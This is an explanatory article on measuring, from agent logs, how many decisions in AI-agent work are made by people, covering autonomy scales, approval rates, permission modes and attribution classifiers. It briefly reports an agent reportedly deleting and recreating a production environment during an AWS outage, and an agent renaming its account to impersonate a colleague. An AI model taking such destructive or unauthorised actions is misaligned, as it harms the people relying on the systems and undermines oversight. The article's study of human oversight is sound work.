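# Measuring how much of an AI agent's work was decided by people, from its logs

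## What does it mean to say that a human or an AI made a decision?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by using software tools in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. People usually set the goal, steer the agent, and approve or refuse some of its steps. This mixed kind of work is called an agentic workflow. The outcome, such as a computer program or a ruling on an insurance claim, depends on many decisions, some made by people and the rest by the AI. The software keeps a running record of the work, called a log. Researchers and AI companies have begun to use these logs to estimate the human share, which is the fraction of the decisions, or of their total weight, credited to people under a stated rule.

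One reason to want that number is to assign blame. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times account in which engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and, as Fortune (2026) reported, attributed the outage to "user error". The two accounts are compatible, because engineers decided to let the agent change the system and the agent, if the reporting is right, decided on the deletion.

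Another reason is that some legal protections depend on whether a person with "the authority and competence to change the decision" took part, a phrase from EU guidance quoted in *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019). A third reason is safety. Agents can take wrong actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and nobody can list and test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to supervise the agent while it runs. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. A fourth reason is that public claims about how much work AI now does vary widely depending on what one counts.

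### What a log contains

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses "log" to mean any record generated by using an AI system. A log can include what people typed, what the model wrote, which tools it called, what they returned, times and error codes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows parts of a short log from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks in one line for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model writes a note of its reasoning and then requests a tool call, a single action that the agent takes through software. Here the call is a command that displays the README's current text. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the whole record back to the model, which can then request another call. An agent could make hundreds of calls before it stops.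 The loop ends when the model requests no further call and writes to the user, in this case to say that it has added a diagram explaining the client/server architecture. Everything from the user's message to that stop is one turn. A second turn begins when the user replies that the diagram is not bad but lacks something.

An agent sometimes has to stop in the middle of a turn and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a prompt that shows what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options. Which actions trigger a prompt depends on the type of tool and the mode the user has selected. In one mode, a classifier (software that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews actions in the person's place, so a person may never have seen an action that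 the log records as approved.

The README log is short, but it contains several decision points, where the work could have gone at least two ways and went one. The user decided that there would be a diagram and which file it would go in. The agent decided to read the file first and how to draw the diagram. It also decided that the diagram would explain the client/server architecture. Researchers separate planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done, from execution decisions, about how to carry out a chosen plan. The choice of subject is harder to classify because it looks like planning, but the user left it open and the agent made it. The user's later complaint reversed part of that decision.

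### Actions, choices and effects

The sentence "a person made this decision" can mean that the person performed the action, that the person chose between the alternatives, or that the person's choice changed the outcome. People can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

Programmers who work with agents make many of the decisions but perform few of the actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent took around ten actions per user message, so people performed roughly one action in eleven if each message counts as an action. They made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. These decision percentages are averages over very different sessions, and they come from a language model's reading of each one. Someone could still cite the same data to report either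 that AI does nine-tenths of the work or that people are mostly in charge.

The reverse case, in which a person performs many actions but makes few choices, is older than AI agents. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes border police who search air passengers after an algorithm has scored the passengers' booking records and social media data for links to crime. The officer carries out the search and remains personally liable for mistakes. In principle the officer may ignore the algorithm's suggestion, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that anyone does, partly because the police use the searches to test whether the algorithm works. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from conversations with people who know the practice, and there is no count of how often officers declined to search. If Wagner is right, though, a log of the border post would record a human as carrying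 out every search, even though the algorithm had picked every person searched. Wagner calls this quasi-automation.

A person can also make a real choice that has no effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this a pseudo-option and gives the example of a stop button that does not work. Someone who presses it has weighed the situation and decided to stop the machine, but the machine keeps running.

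People can have a large effect on an agent's work without doing anything while it runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers limited the agent before giving it a task, drew up plans with it, and reviewed what it produced. One kept a list of things that the agent must never delete. A line in such a list can rule out an action in every later session without anyone having to step in again. Most of the developers rarely watched the agent work, so a measure that counted only interventions during the run would have missed most of what they did.

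### Consequential decisions, rubber-stamping and genuine oversight

Most of an agent's individual actions hardly matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over a series of innocent-looking steps. Still, a count of actions is mostly a count of file reads and small edits, so the useful unit is the consequential decision, one whose alternatives differ materially in cost, harm, rights or reversibility. For example, whether a family gets paid for its burnt kitchen is a consequential decision, while the order in which an agent opens two files is an inconsequential one.

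Organisations also tend to assign human reviewers to consequential decisions, but a reviewer's approval can mean very little. A reviewer rubber-stamps an output when they would have approved it whether or not it was wrong. Aghion and Tirole (1997) described how this comes about in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss picks the project she prefers if she has found out, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a project she chose herself could easily be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a fraction (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, although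 the boss could overrule every one of them. If the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate has real authority in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases.

In this model, approving a project unread is the boss's best move rather than a sign of laziness, given how little she knows and provided that her interests overlap to some degree with the subordinate's. The result depends on *E*, which falls when she is overloaded. A boss with too many matters under her has little time to learn about each, so she approves many projects that she would have rejected had she looked. A clerk with a long queue of an AI agent's recommendations is in much the same position.

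Genuine oversight is review by someone with the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome, whose verdict depends on whether the output is right. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar standard by asking what a person needs to reduce a risk. The person must be able to do something about the risk (causal power), know that it exists and what would avert it (epistemic access), be able to decide on that course and follow it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Self-control can fail through no fault of the person, for instance when watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal mind would wander.

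On their account, the first three of these conditions also make somebody morally responsible for an outcome. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This finding is about feelings of responsibility, and a court or an employer may judge responsibility differently.

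Wagner offers a more practical checklist for identifying a person who only rubber-stamps a machine's decisions. It covers how much time the person has for each case, how well qualified and supported they are, whether they have all the relevant information, how much of the liability they bear if things go wrong, and how often they disagree with the machine. On Wagner's view, someone who very rarely disagrees probably has too little power. This last test can mislead, because if a machine is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will disagree with it only once in 100, almost as rarely as a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

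### A thousand insurance claims

An invented example illustrates these ideas, and later sections return to it. An insurer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 claims. A manager wrote the policy the agent must follow. For each claim, the agent chooses what evidence to request, values the loss and recommends payment or denial. A clerk then approves or reverses the recommendation. The agent recommends 800 payments and 200 denials, and the clerk reverses 20 of the payments and 10 of the denials.

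| Agent's recommendation | Clerk approves | Clerk reverses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Deny | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The clerk approves 97% of the recommendations, and the insurer ends up paying 790 claims and denying 210.

One way to measure how much people decided is to count actions. If each claim is divided into four steps (evidence, valuation, recommendation and verdict), the agent performs 3,000 steps and the clerk 1,000, so people account for a quarter of the actions. This share depends heavily on what counts as an action. A single request for evidence may take a dozen tool calls, and counting each call separately would make the human share very small.

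If we count choices, the clerk had one narrow choice per claim. Nobody asked the clerk which documents to request or what the loss was worth. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes the same problem with office agents, which have already made the underlying decisions by the time the user sees the output. If the agent undervalued the damage because it never asked for a repair invoice, the clerk can approve the payment in good conscience and the claimant will still be underpaid.

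How much the clerk decided, measured by effect, depends on what would have happened without a clerk. If the agent's recommendations would have taken effect anyway, the clerk changed 30 outcomes, or 3%. If no money could have left the company without a clerk's signature, all 790 payments depended on the clerk, including any that the clerk signed without looking.

The manager's role is even harder to classify. In the terms of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the clerk is "in the loop", approving each decision, while the manager is "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. The manager handled none of the 1,000 claims, but one sentence in the policy, such as an exclusion for damage from slow leaks, could account for a large part of the 200 recommended denials. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a human as in the loop only if that person has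 meaningful influence over particular cases, and they leave out the people who designed the system. By that definition, the manager probably contributes nothing to the human share. A definition that traced effects to their source might give the manager a larger share than the clerk and the agent combined.

The log of these claims would hold the policy text, the agent's requests and valuations, 1,000 recommendations and 1,000 verdicts, each with a time. It would show that a clerk had the power to reverse the agent and used it 30 times, but not whether those reversals were correct or whether the clerk read the other 970 files. A clerk who studies every claim and corrects the 30 mistakes he finds could leave the same table of approvals and reversals as one who reverses 30 claims at random to look busy. To tell which clerk the insurer employs, an auditor would need more than that table, either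 from the log or from outside it.

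## What do measures of agent autonomy tell us?

An auditor at the insurer could begin by asking how autonomous the claims agent is, meaning how much it does without human direction. Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, mostly based on their design. More recently, AI companies have computed indicators of autonomy from logs, such as how long an agent runs before it stops.

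### Scales that grade a design

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles and robot arms that people operate from a distance, and set out a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer acts without consulting anyone.

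A single level poorly describes a machine that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split automation into four functions that can each have their own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The insurer's agent would score near the top on acquiring and analysing information, because it requests the evidence and values the loss by itself. It would score around the middle on selecting a decision, because a clerk has to approve each recommendation. An overall score would hide that the clerk decides using information the agent chose.

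According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales for AI agents grade how well the agent performs tasks, some grade the agent's role and others grade the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

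| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
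| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Neighbouring levels can differ only in how the agent asks a question. Suppose a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it. The user makes the final decision at both levels, but at level 4 the agent has already narrowed the choice to one option.

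*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes finding an agent's level by scoring the software that controls it, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how the user and the agent interact. They propose giving the agent a test task with a helper available, and increasing the helper's involvement each round until the agent's score passes a threshold. The least involvement needed to pass would determine the level. This test does not fit well with their own definition, because a more capable agent would pass with less help and so get a higher level, even if its developers had designed it to consult the user constantly.

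A design level is also a poor guide to what people do in their role. The insurer's clerk is an approver whether he studies every file or none. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept a colleague's point that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This matters because companies may use the levels to decide how much control an agent needs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for instance, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

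Users can also change the design. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, although the default settings at the time made every user an approver.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied designs on a much larger scale in *Who Delegates to AI?*, analysing about 888,000 skill files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A skill file contains instructions for an agent to do a particular task. Their Agentic Adoption Index compares the descriptions in these files with nearly 18,000 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations. An occupation scores highly if its important tasks closely resemble those in published skill files. The index matches what AI is technically able to do more closely than it matches what people use chatbots for.

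Lee and colleagues prefer these files to usage logs as evidence of delegation. One session can contain several tasks or only part of one, and a logged request could be a casual experiment or something the worker relies on. Writing a skill file takes more commitment. But someone can publish a file and never run it, so the index measures what people have prepared to delegate. Only logs can show whether an agent used a file and how often a person stepped in when it did.

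### How long agents run and how much they do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sources of data. Claude Code provided whole sessions, but nearly all of them involved programming. The public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models, covered thousands of customers in many fields. However, the researchers could see only individual API tool calls and could not reliably join them into sessions.

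Anthropic measured turn duration in Claude Code, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work. The later fall may have come partly from a change in who was using the agent, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February.

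Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that divides the work among several subagents. A turn can also be long because the agent is idle. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which covers Claude Code use at other companies, reports a 99.9th percentile turn duration of 94 minutes. A small sample of the longest runs included an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing. The median was one minute, which is the shortest duration possible under the report's formula because it counts whole minutes and adds one.

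Jellyfish also estimated the share of each turn during which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of this difference could come from turn length alone, because five minutes of human activity is 50% of a ten-minute turn but 5% of a hundred-minute one.

Duration and number of actions can be misleading measures of autonomy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, so the agent would count as highly autonomous by either measure, but only the renaming and the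 misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

Actions per prompt is the number of tool calls an agent makes for each message from a person. It does not depend on how fast the machine is, but it does count pointless steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty, which would make a failing agent look four times as autonomous as one that got everything right the first time. The measure also combines planning decisions, execution decisions and steps that involve hardly any decision, as in the figure of around ten actions per message that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

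*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents in other industries. Of the 306 responses, Pan and colleagues analysed the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey ended in October 2025, so practice may well have changed since.

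According to their interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of 20 deployments, which a count of steps doesn't capture. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Even if it took a hundred steps without interruption, people would have made many of the planning decisions before it started.

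### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Other indicators count the moments when control passes, or could pass, between the agent and the user. In a fully auto-approved session, the user approves no action by hand. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions worked this way about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The company thinks users gradually came to trust the agent, but Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some may just have got round to changing the setting. The most experienced users may also be unusual. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day or more.

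More experienced users also interrupted the agent in the middle of its work more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic argues that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, so the rise in interruptions "indicates some form of active monitoring".

Another possible explanation Anthropic lists, among others, is that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, and someone who can refuse an action at a prompt has less need to interrupt. As a rough check, suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether a session is auto-approved, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If the auto-approved share rises from 20% to 40%, the overall rate goes from 5% to 9% only if users interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved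 sessions and 1% in the rest. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the shift to auto-approval probably accounts for only part of the rise.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Anthropic's results offer some support for this explanation, because people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. A fairer test of the monitoring theory would compare new and experienced users on equally difficult tasks with the same permission settings.

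The reasons users interrupt make the theory even harder to judge. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, which is roughly what one would expect from someone watching the work. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Active monitoring plausibly describes what some experienced users do, but a 9% interruption rate cannot show how closely anyone watched the other 91% of turns. The pattern also may not hold outside programming, because programmers can test code before releasing it, while checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one.

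The agent can also return control to the user by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped, using 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%), and seeking approval (11%).

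These questions vary widely in how much they leave to the user. When an agent asks which approach to take, the user makes a planning decision, although the agent has drawn up the options. A request for a password leaves the user almost nothing to decide. Counting the two alike would overstate the human share of decisions. The count also doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. An agent that asked about every file name but deleted a database without telling the user first could still score well.

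The number of interventions per session measures how often people step in. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. Success would probably not have doubled if staff had merely stopped paying attention, although the success figure covers only the hardest tasks.

The fall in interventions among staff and the rise in interruptions among experienced users can both be true, because the groups differ and the first is counted per session and the second per turn. If a session used to have 100 turns and 5 interventions and now has 30 turns and 3 interventions, the count per session has fallen, but the rate per turn has doubled from 5% to 10%. Someone could cite the same logs as evidence that people are stepping in less or that they are stepping in more.

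### Scoring a million tool calls

Anthropic had Claude score each of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample from customer-built agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

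Autonomy scores often did not match risk scores. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low if real money was involved, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing actions, not for estimating what share of the decisions the agent made.

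Claude judged that 73% of the calls had some form of human involvement. It found at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, for 80% of them. Human involvement was less common on complex work (67% of calls) than on the simplest tasks (87%). One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

Anthropic describes its involvement figures as an upper bound because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Claude judged each call from its context, including the conversation so far, which often contains a person's words even when nobody is steering the agent. For instance, an agent that moderates messages reads a user's message, but that user is not supervising it. The researchers checked Claude's answers by hand and found that it was nearly always correct when it said no human was involved,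 but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If one in ten of the calls that Claude marked as having a human in the loop had none, the true share would be about 66% rather than 73%.

The bound covers only human involvement that was visible to Claude. If the insurer's clerk approved claims in a separate program, the API data might contain no sign of the clerk. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. One coding agent that makes a thousand file edits counts as much as a hundred agents that make ten calls each. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The 73% is therefore a share of tool calls, and the share of agents or of consequential decisions with a human involved could be quite different.

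### When the default changes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), in March 2026 users had to approve every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) by default. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode, where a classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous. Anthropic made the switch after tests in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations initially had to opt in. In October the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

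The switch removed many human approvals from the logs. Someone who approved a hundred commands in July might approve none in September while doing the same work, because auto mode goes back to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The share of sessions without manual approval would rise even if people trusted the agent no more than before. Turns could also get longer, since Anthropic expects the agent to work for longer stretches when it does not have to wait for permission.

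A change of default can even make reviewers look more careful. Before the switch, users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and 10 plans, and rejects 3 prompts and 4 plans. She rejects 7 of the 110 requests, or about 6%. Without the prompts, her rejection rate rises to 40%, although she is no more careful than before.

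By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let almost any command through. Writing such a rule is one human decision that can cover thousands of later actions. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so the classifier now decides whether to allow actions that the user had approved in advance. An analyst comparing logs from before and after August would need to know each session's permission mode and active rules before concluding that people had changed how they supervise agents.

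## How can a log be used to say who made each decision?

Decision attribution tries to determine from a log's content who chose the direction of the work. Counts of actions and interruptions show only how often control passed between a person and an agent. To attribute decisions, an analyst divides the log into decision points, labels each one as planning or execution, and assigns it to the person or the AI. The analyst then computes the person's share of each kind of decision for every session.

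In the first turn of the short Codex log about a README diagram, for example, the user made two clear planning decisions and the agent chose the diagram's subject, which is harder to classify. The user made two of the three planning decisions (67%) if that choice counts as planning, or both of them (100%) if it counts as execution. Either way, the user made none of the execution decisions.

Analysts use an attribution classifier, a language model that reads a log, lists the decisions in it and assigns each to the person or the AI. They don't search for particular words because that would miss most decisions. An agent that installs a particular database, for example, may never mention that it had a choice. Dubois and colleagues tried a word search on the easier problem of finding logs in which an agent had refused a task. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed refusals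 that the models had phrased differently.

### What Anthropic's classifier found

The earlier figures for Claude Code, that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions on average, come from Anthropic's June 2026 study by Zoe Hitzig and colleagues. The study covered roughly 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default, list all the meaningful decisions in a session and attribute each one to Claude or to the user. Planning decisions were as defined earlier, and execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. A separate appendix contains the full prompt. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read individual transcripts.

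Anthropic concludes from the two averages that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That conclusion depends partly on which decisions the researchers counted as planning. Many engineers would call the choice of programming language a planning decision, since a team may have to use the language for years.

The overall human share depends on the mix of planning and execution decisions, so it can't be calculated from the two averages alone. In a session with equal numbers of each, someone who made 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions made 45% of the total. With four execution decisions for every planning decision, the same person made 30%. Averaging over sessions also gives a session with few decisions as much weight as one with many. If a user makes 2 of 2 planning decisions in one session and 8 of 20 in another, the average share is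 70%, but the user made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%.

Anthropic also compared who made the decisions with how much the agent did after each prompt. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about 8 actions per prompt, slightly below the overall average. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. About 2% of all sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. The link between decisions and actions is consistent with a working classifier, but it is weak evidence for one. A longer run of agent work contains more agent decisions to list, so the agent's share of decisions could rise with its number of actions even if the classifier often credited decisions to the wrong party.

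Long runs also do not always mean the user has given up control. Sessions in which Claude rated the user an expert at the task had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with about 5 for novices. Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, so some of those 12 actions probably carried out decisions the expert had already made. Experts also do different work. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale, which compounds to about 41% over four steps, much less than the raw gap.

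### Who gets credit for a proposal?

Anthropic's classifier has to give each decision to one party, but people and agents often make a decision between them. One of them proposes something and the other accepts it. An analyst could handle this in at least three ways:

- A proposer rule credits whoever first suggested the course that the work took.
- A final-say rule credits whoever chose or approved it.
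- A split rule gives half the credit to each when one proposes and the other accepts.

Suppose an agent offers three databases and the user picks the first. The agent gets the credit under the proposer rule, the user gets it under the final-say rule, and they share it under the split rule. Recording two decisions may be more accurate, because the agent chose which databases to offer and the user chose among them. But if the agent had marked the first option as recommended, the user may only have been accepting a default. The user's reply in the log would be the same whether they had compared all three or picked the first to get on with the work.

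A user who types "fix it" has decided that something should be fixed. The agent decides what is wrong, how to repair it and when the repair is complete, and the last of these counts as planning under Anthropic's definition. Requests like this can leave important choices to the agent. When Amplifying gave Claude Code 100 open-ended prompts that named no specific tool, such as "add user authentication", the agent picked an identifiable main tool in 85% of 2,430 responses. Under the proposer rule, all of these choices count as the agent's. Under the final-say rule, they count as the user's if the user accepted the result, but the analyst has to decide whether closing the session without complaint counts as acceptance.

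The rules differ most when an agent writes a plan and the user approves it. If the user changes two of a plan's ten decisions and approves the rest, the user's share is 20% under the proposer rule, 60% under the split rule and 100% under the final-say rule.

The final-say rule can credit people with choices they accepted without understanding. In an experiment reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company used an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left, so someone had to choose a stand-in for leaving. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's apparent accuracy of at least 90% was circular. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11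 submitted one with this kind of flaw, and none of the 11 noticed. The final-say rule would still credit them with choosing the stand-in.

The proposer rule has the opposite flaw, because it gives no credit to an engineer who reads an agent's plan line by line and approves it because she would have written the same plan. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has both formal and real authority over the plan, whereas someone who approves it unread has only formal authority. Any rule based only on who proposed and who approved the plan treats these two people the same.

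A person may also have settled a matter before the session began, through standing instructions. Documentation on Mintlify for a planning agent separates "locked decisions", which the agent must implement exactly, from matters left to "Claude's discretion". If the user has specified a software library, the agent must use it, and that choice is a human decision even if no person mentions it during the session. An analyst who looked only at the session might credit the agent, or might leave the choice out because the agent had only one option. If the analyst traced the choice back to the instruction, they would credit whoever wrote it, who could be a colleague of the user or even another agent.

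Some standing instructions leave decisions to the agent. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* includes sample instructions for Codex to move to the next milestone without asking the user, resolve ambiguities on its own and record its decisions in the plan. A person who adopts these instructions makes one decision, to delegate, and the agent makes those that follow. Many instructions settle some questions and leave others to the agent. In the insurance example, the manager decided that the company will not pay for slow leaks, but the agent still decides whether a particular leak was slow.

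| Case | Proposer rule | Final-say rule | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User picks the first of three options | Agent | User | Half each |
| User says "fix it" and accepts the result | User for the goal, agent for the rest | User | User for the goal, half each for the rest |
| User approves the agent's plan unchanged | Agent | User | Half each |
| A standing instruction fixes the choice | Author of the instruction | Author, unless someone changes it | Author, unless someone changes it |

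Anthropic's main text outlines the classifier without giving a rule for decisions that the agent proposes and the user approves, and the choice of rule could change the result a great deal. Suppose a session has ten planning decisions, of which the user comes up with three, the agent proposes four that the user approves, and the agent makes three without asking. The user's share is 70% if approved proposals count as the user's decisions, 50% if they are split evenly between user and agent, and 30% if they count as the agent's. A reader who knows only that people made 70% of the planning decisions cannot tell how many of those the agent suggested.

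### How far to trust the classifier

The accuracy that a classifier needs depends on its use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to define what they want to establish before they start, because this sets the burden of proof. Someone searching for rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, can check each hit by hand and should worry mainly about incidents the search misses. In an average over 400,000 sessions, random errors mostly cancel out, so the main danger is a classifier that consistently attributes too many decisions to one party.

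Even a small bias towards crediting the user can distort the results. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the user's decisions but wrongly credits the user with 10% of the agent's. If the true human share is *s*, the measured share is 0.95*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*). A measured planning share of 70% then implies a true share of about 71%, because the errors nearly cancel. But a measured execution share of 20% implies a true share of only about 12%. The classifier is right more than 90% of the time, yet it overstates people's role in execution by about two-thirds, because the agent makes most of those decisions and 10% of them are credited to the user.

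Anthropic describes two checks on the study's classifiers as a group. Their labels varied with telemetry, the data that software records automatically, in the expected directions, and matched those of a strong reference model on most sessions. Telemetry is a good check on some labels. For instance, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But a count of changed lines does not show whose idea the change was, so telemetry can test decision attribution only indirectly.

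Agreement with a stronger model is also limited evidence, because both models can make the same mistake. Anthropic's earlier study found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement in tool calls. If both models attribute a decision to the user whenever the user has mentioned the topic, they will agree and both be wrong. "The majority of sessions" is also a weak standard, since 51% agreement would meet it.

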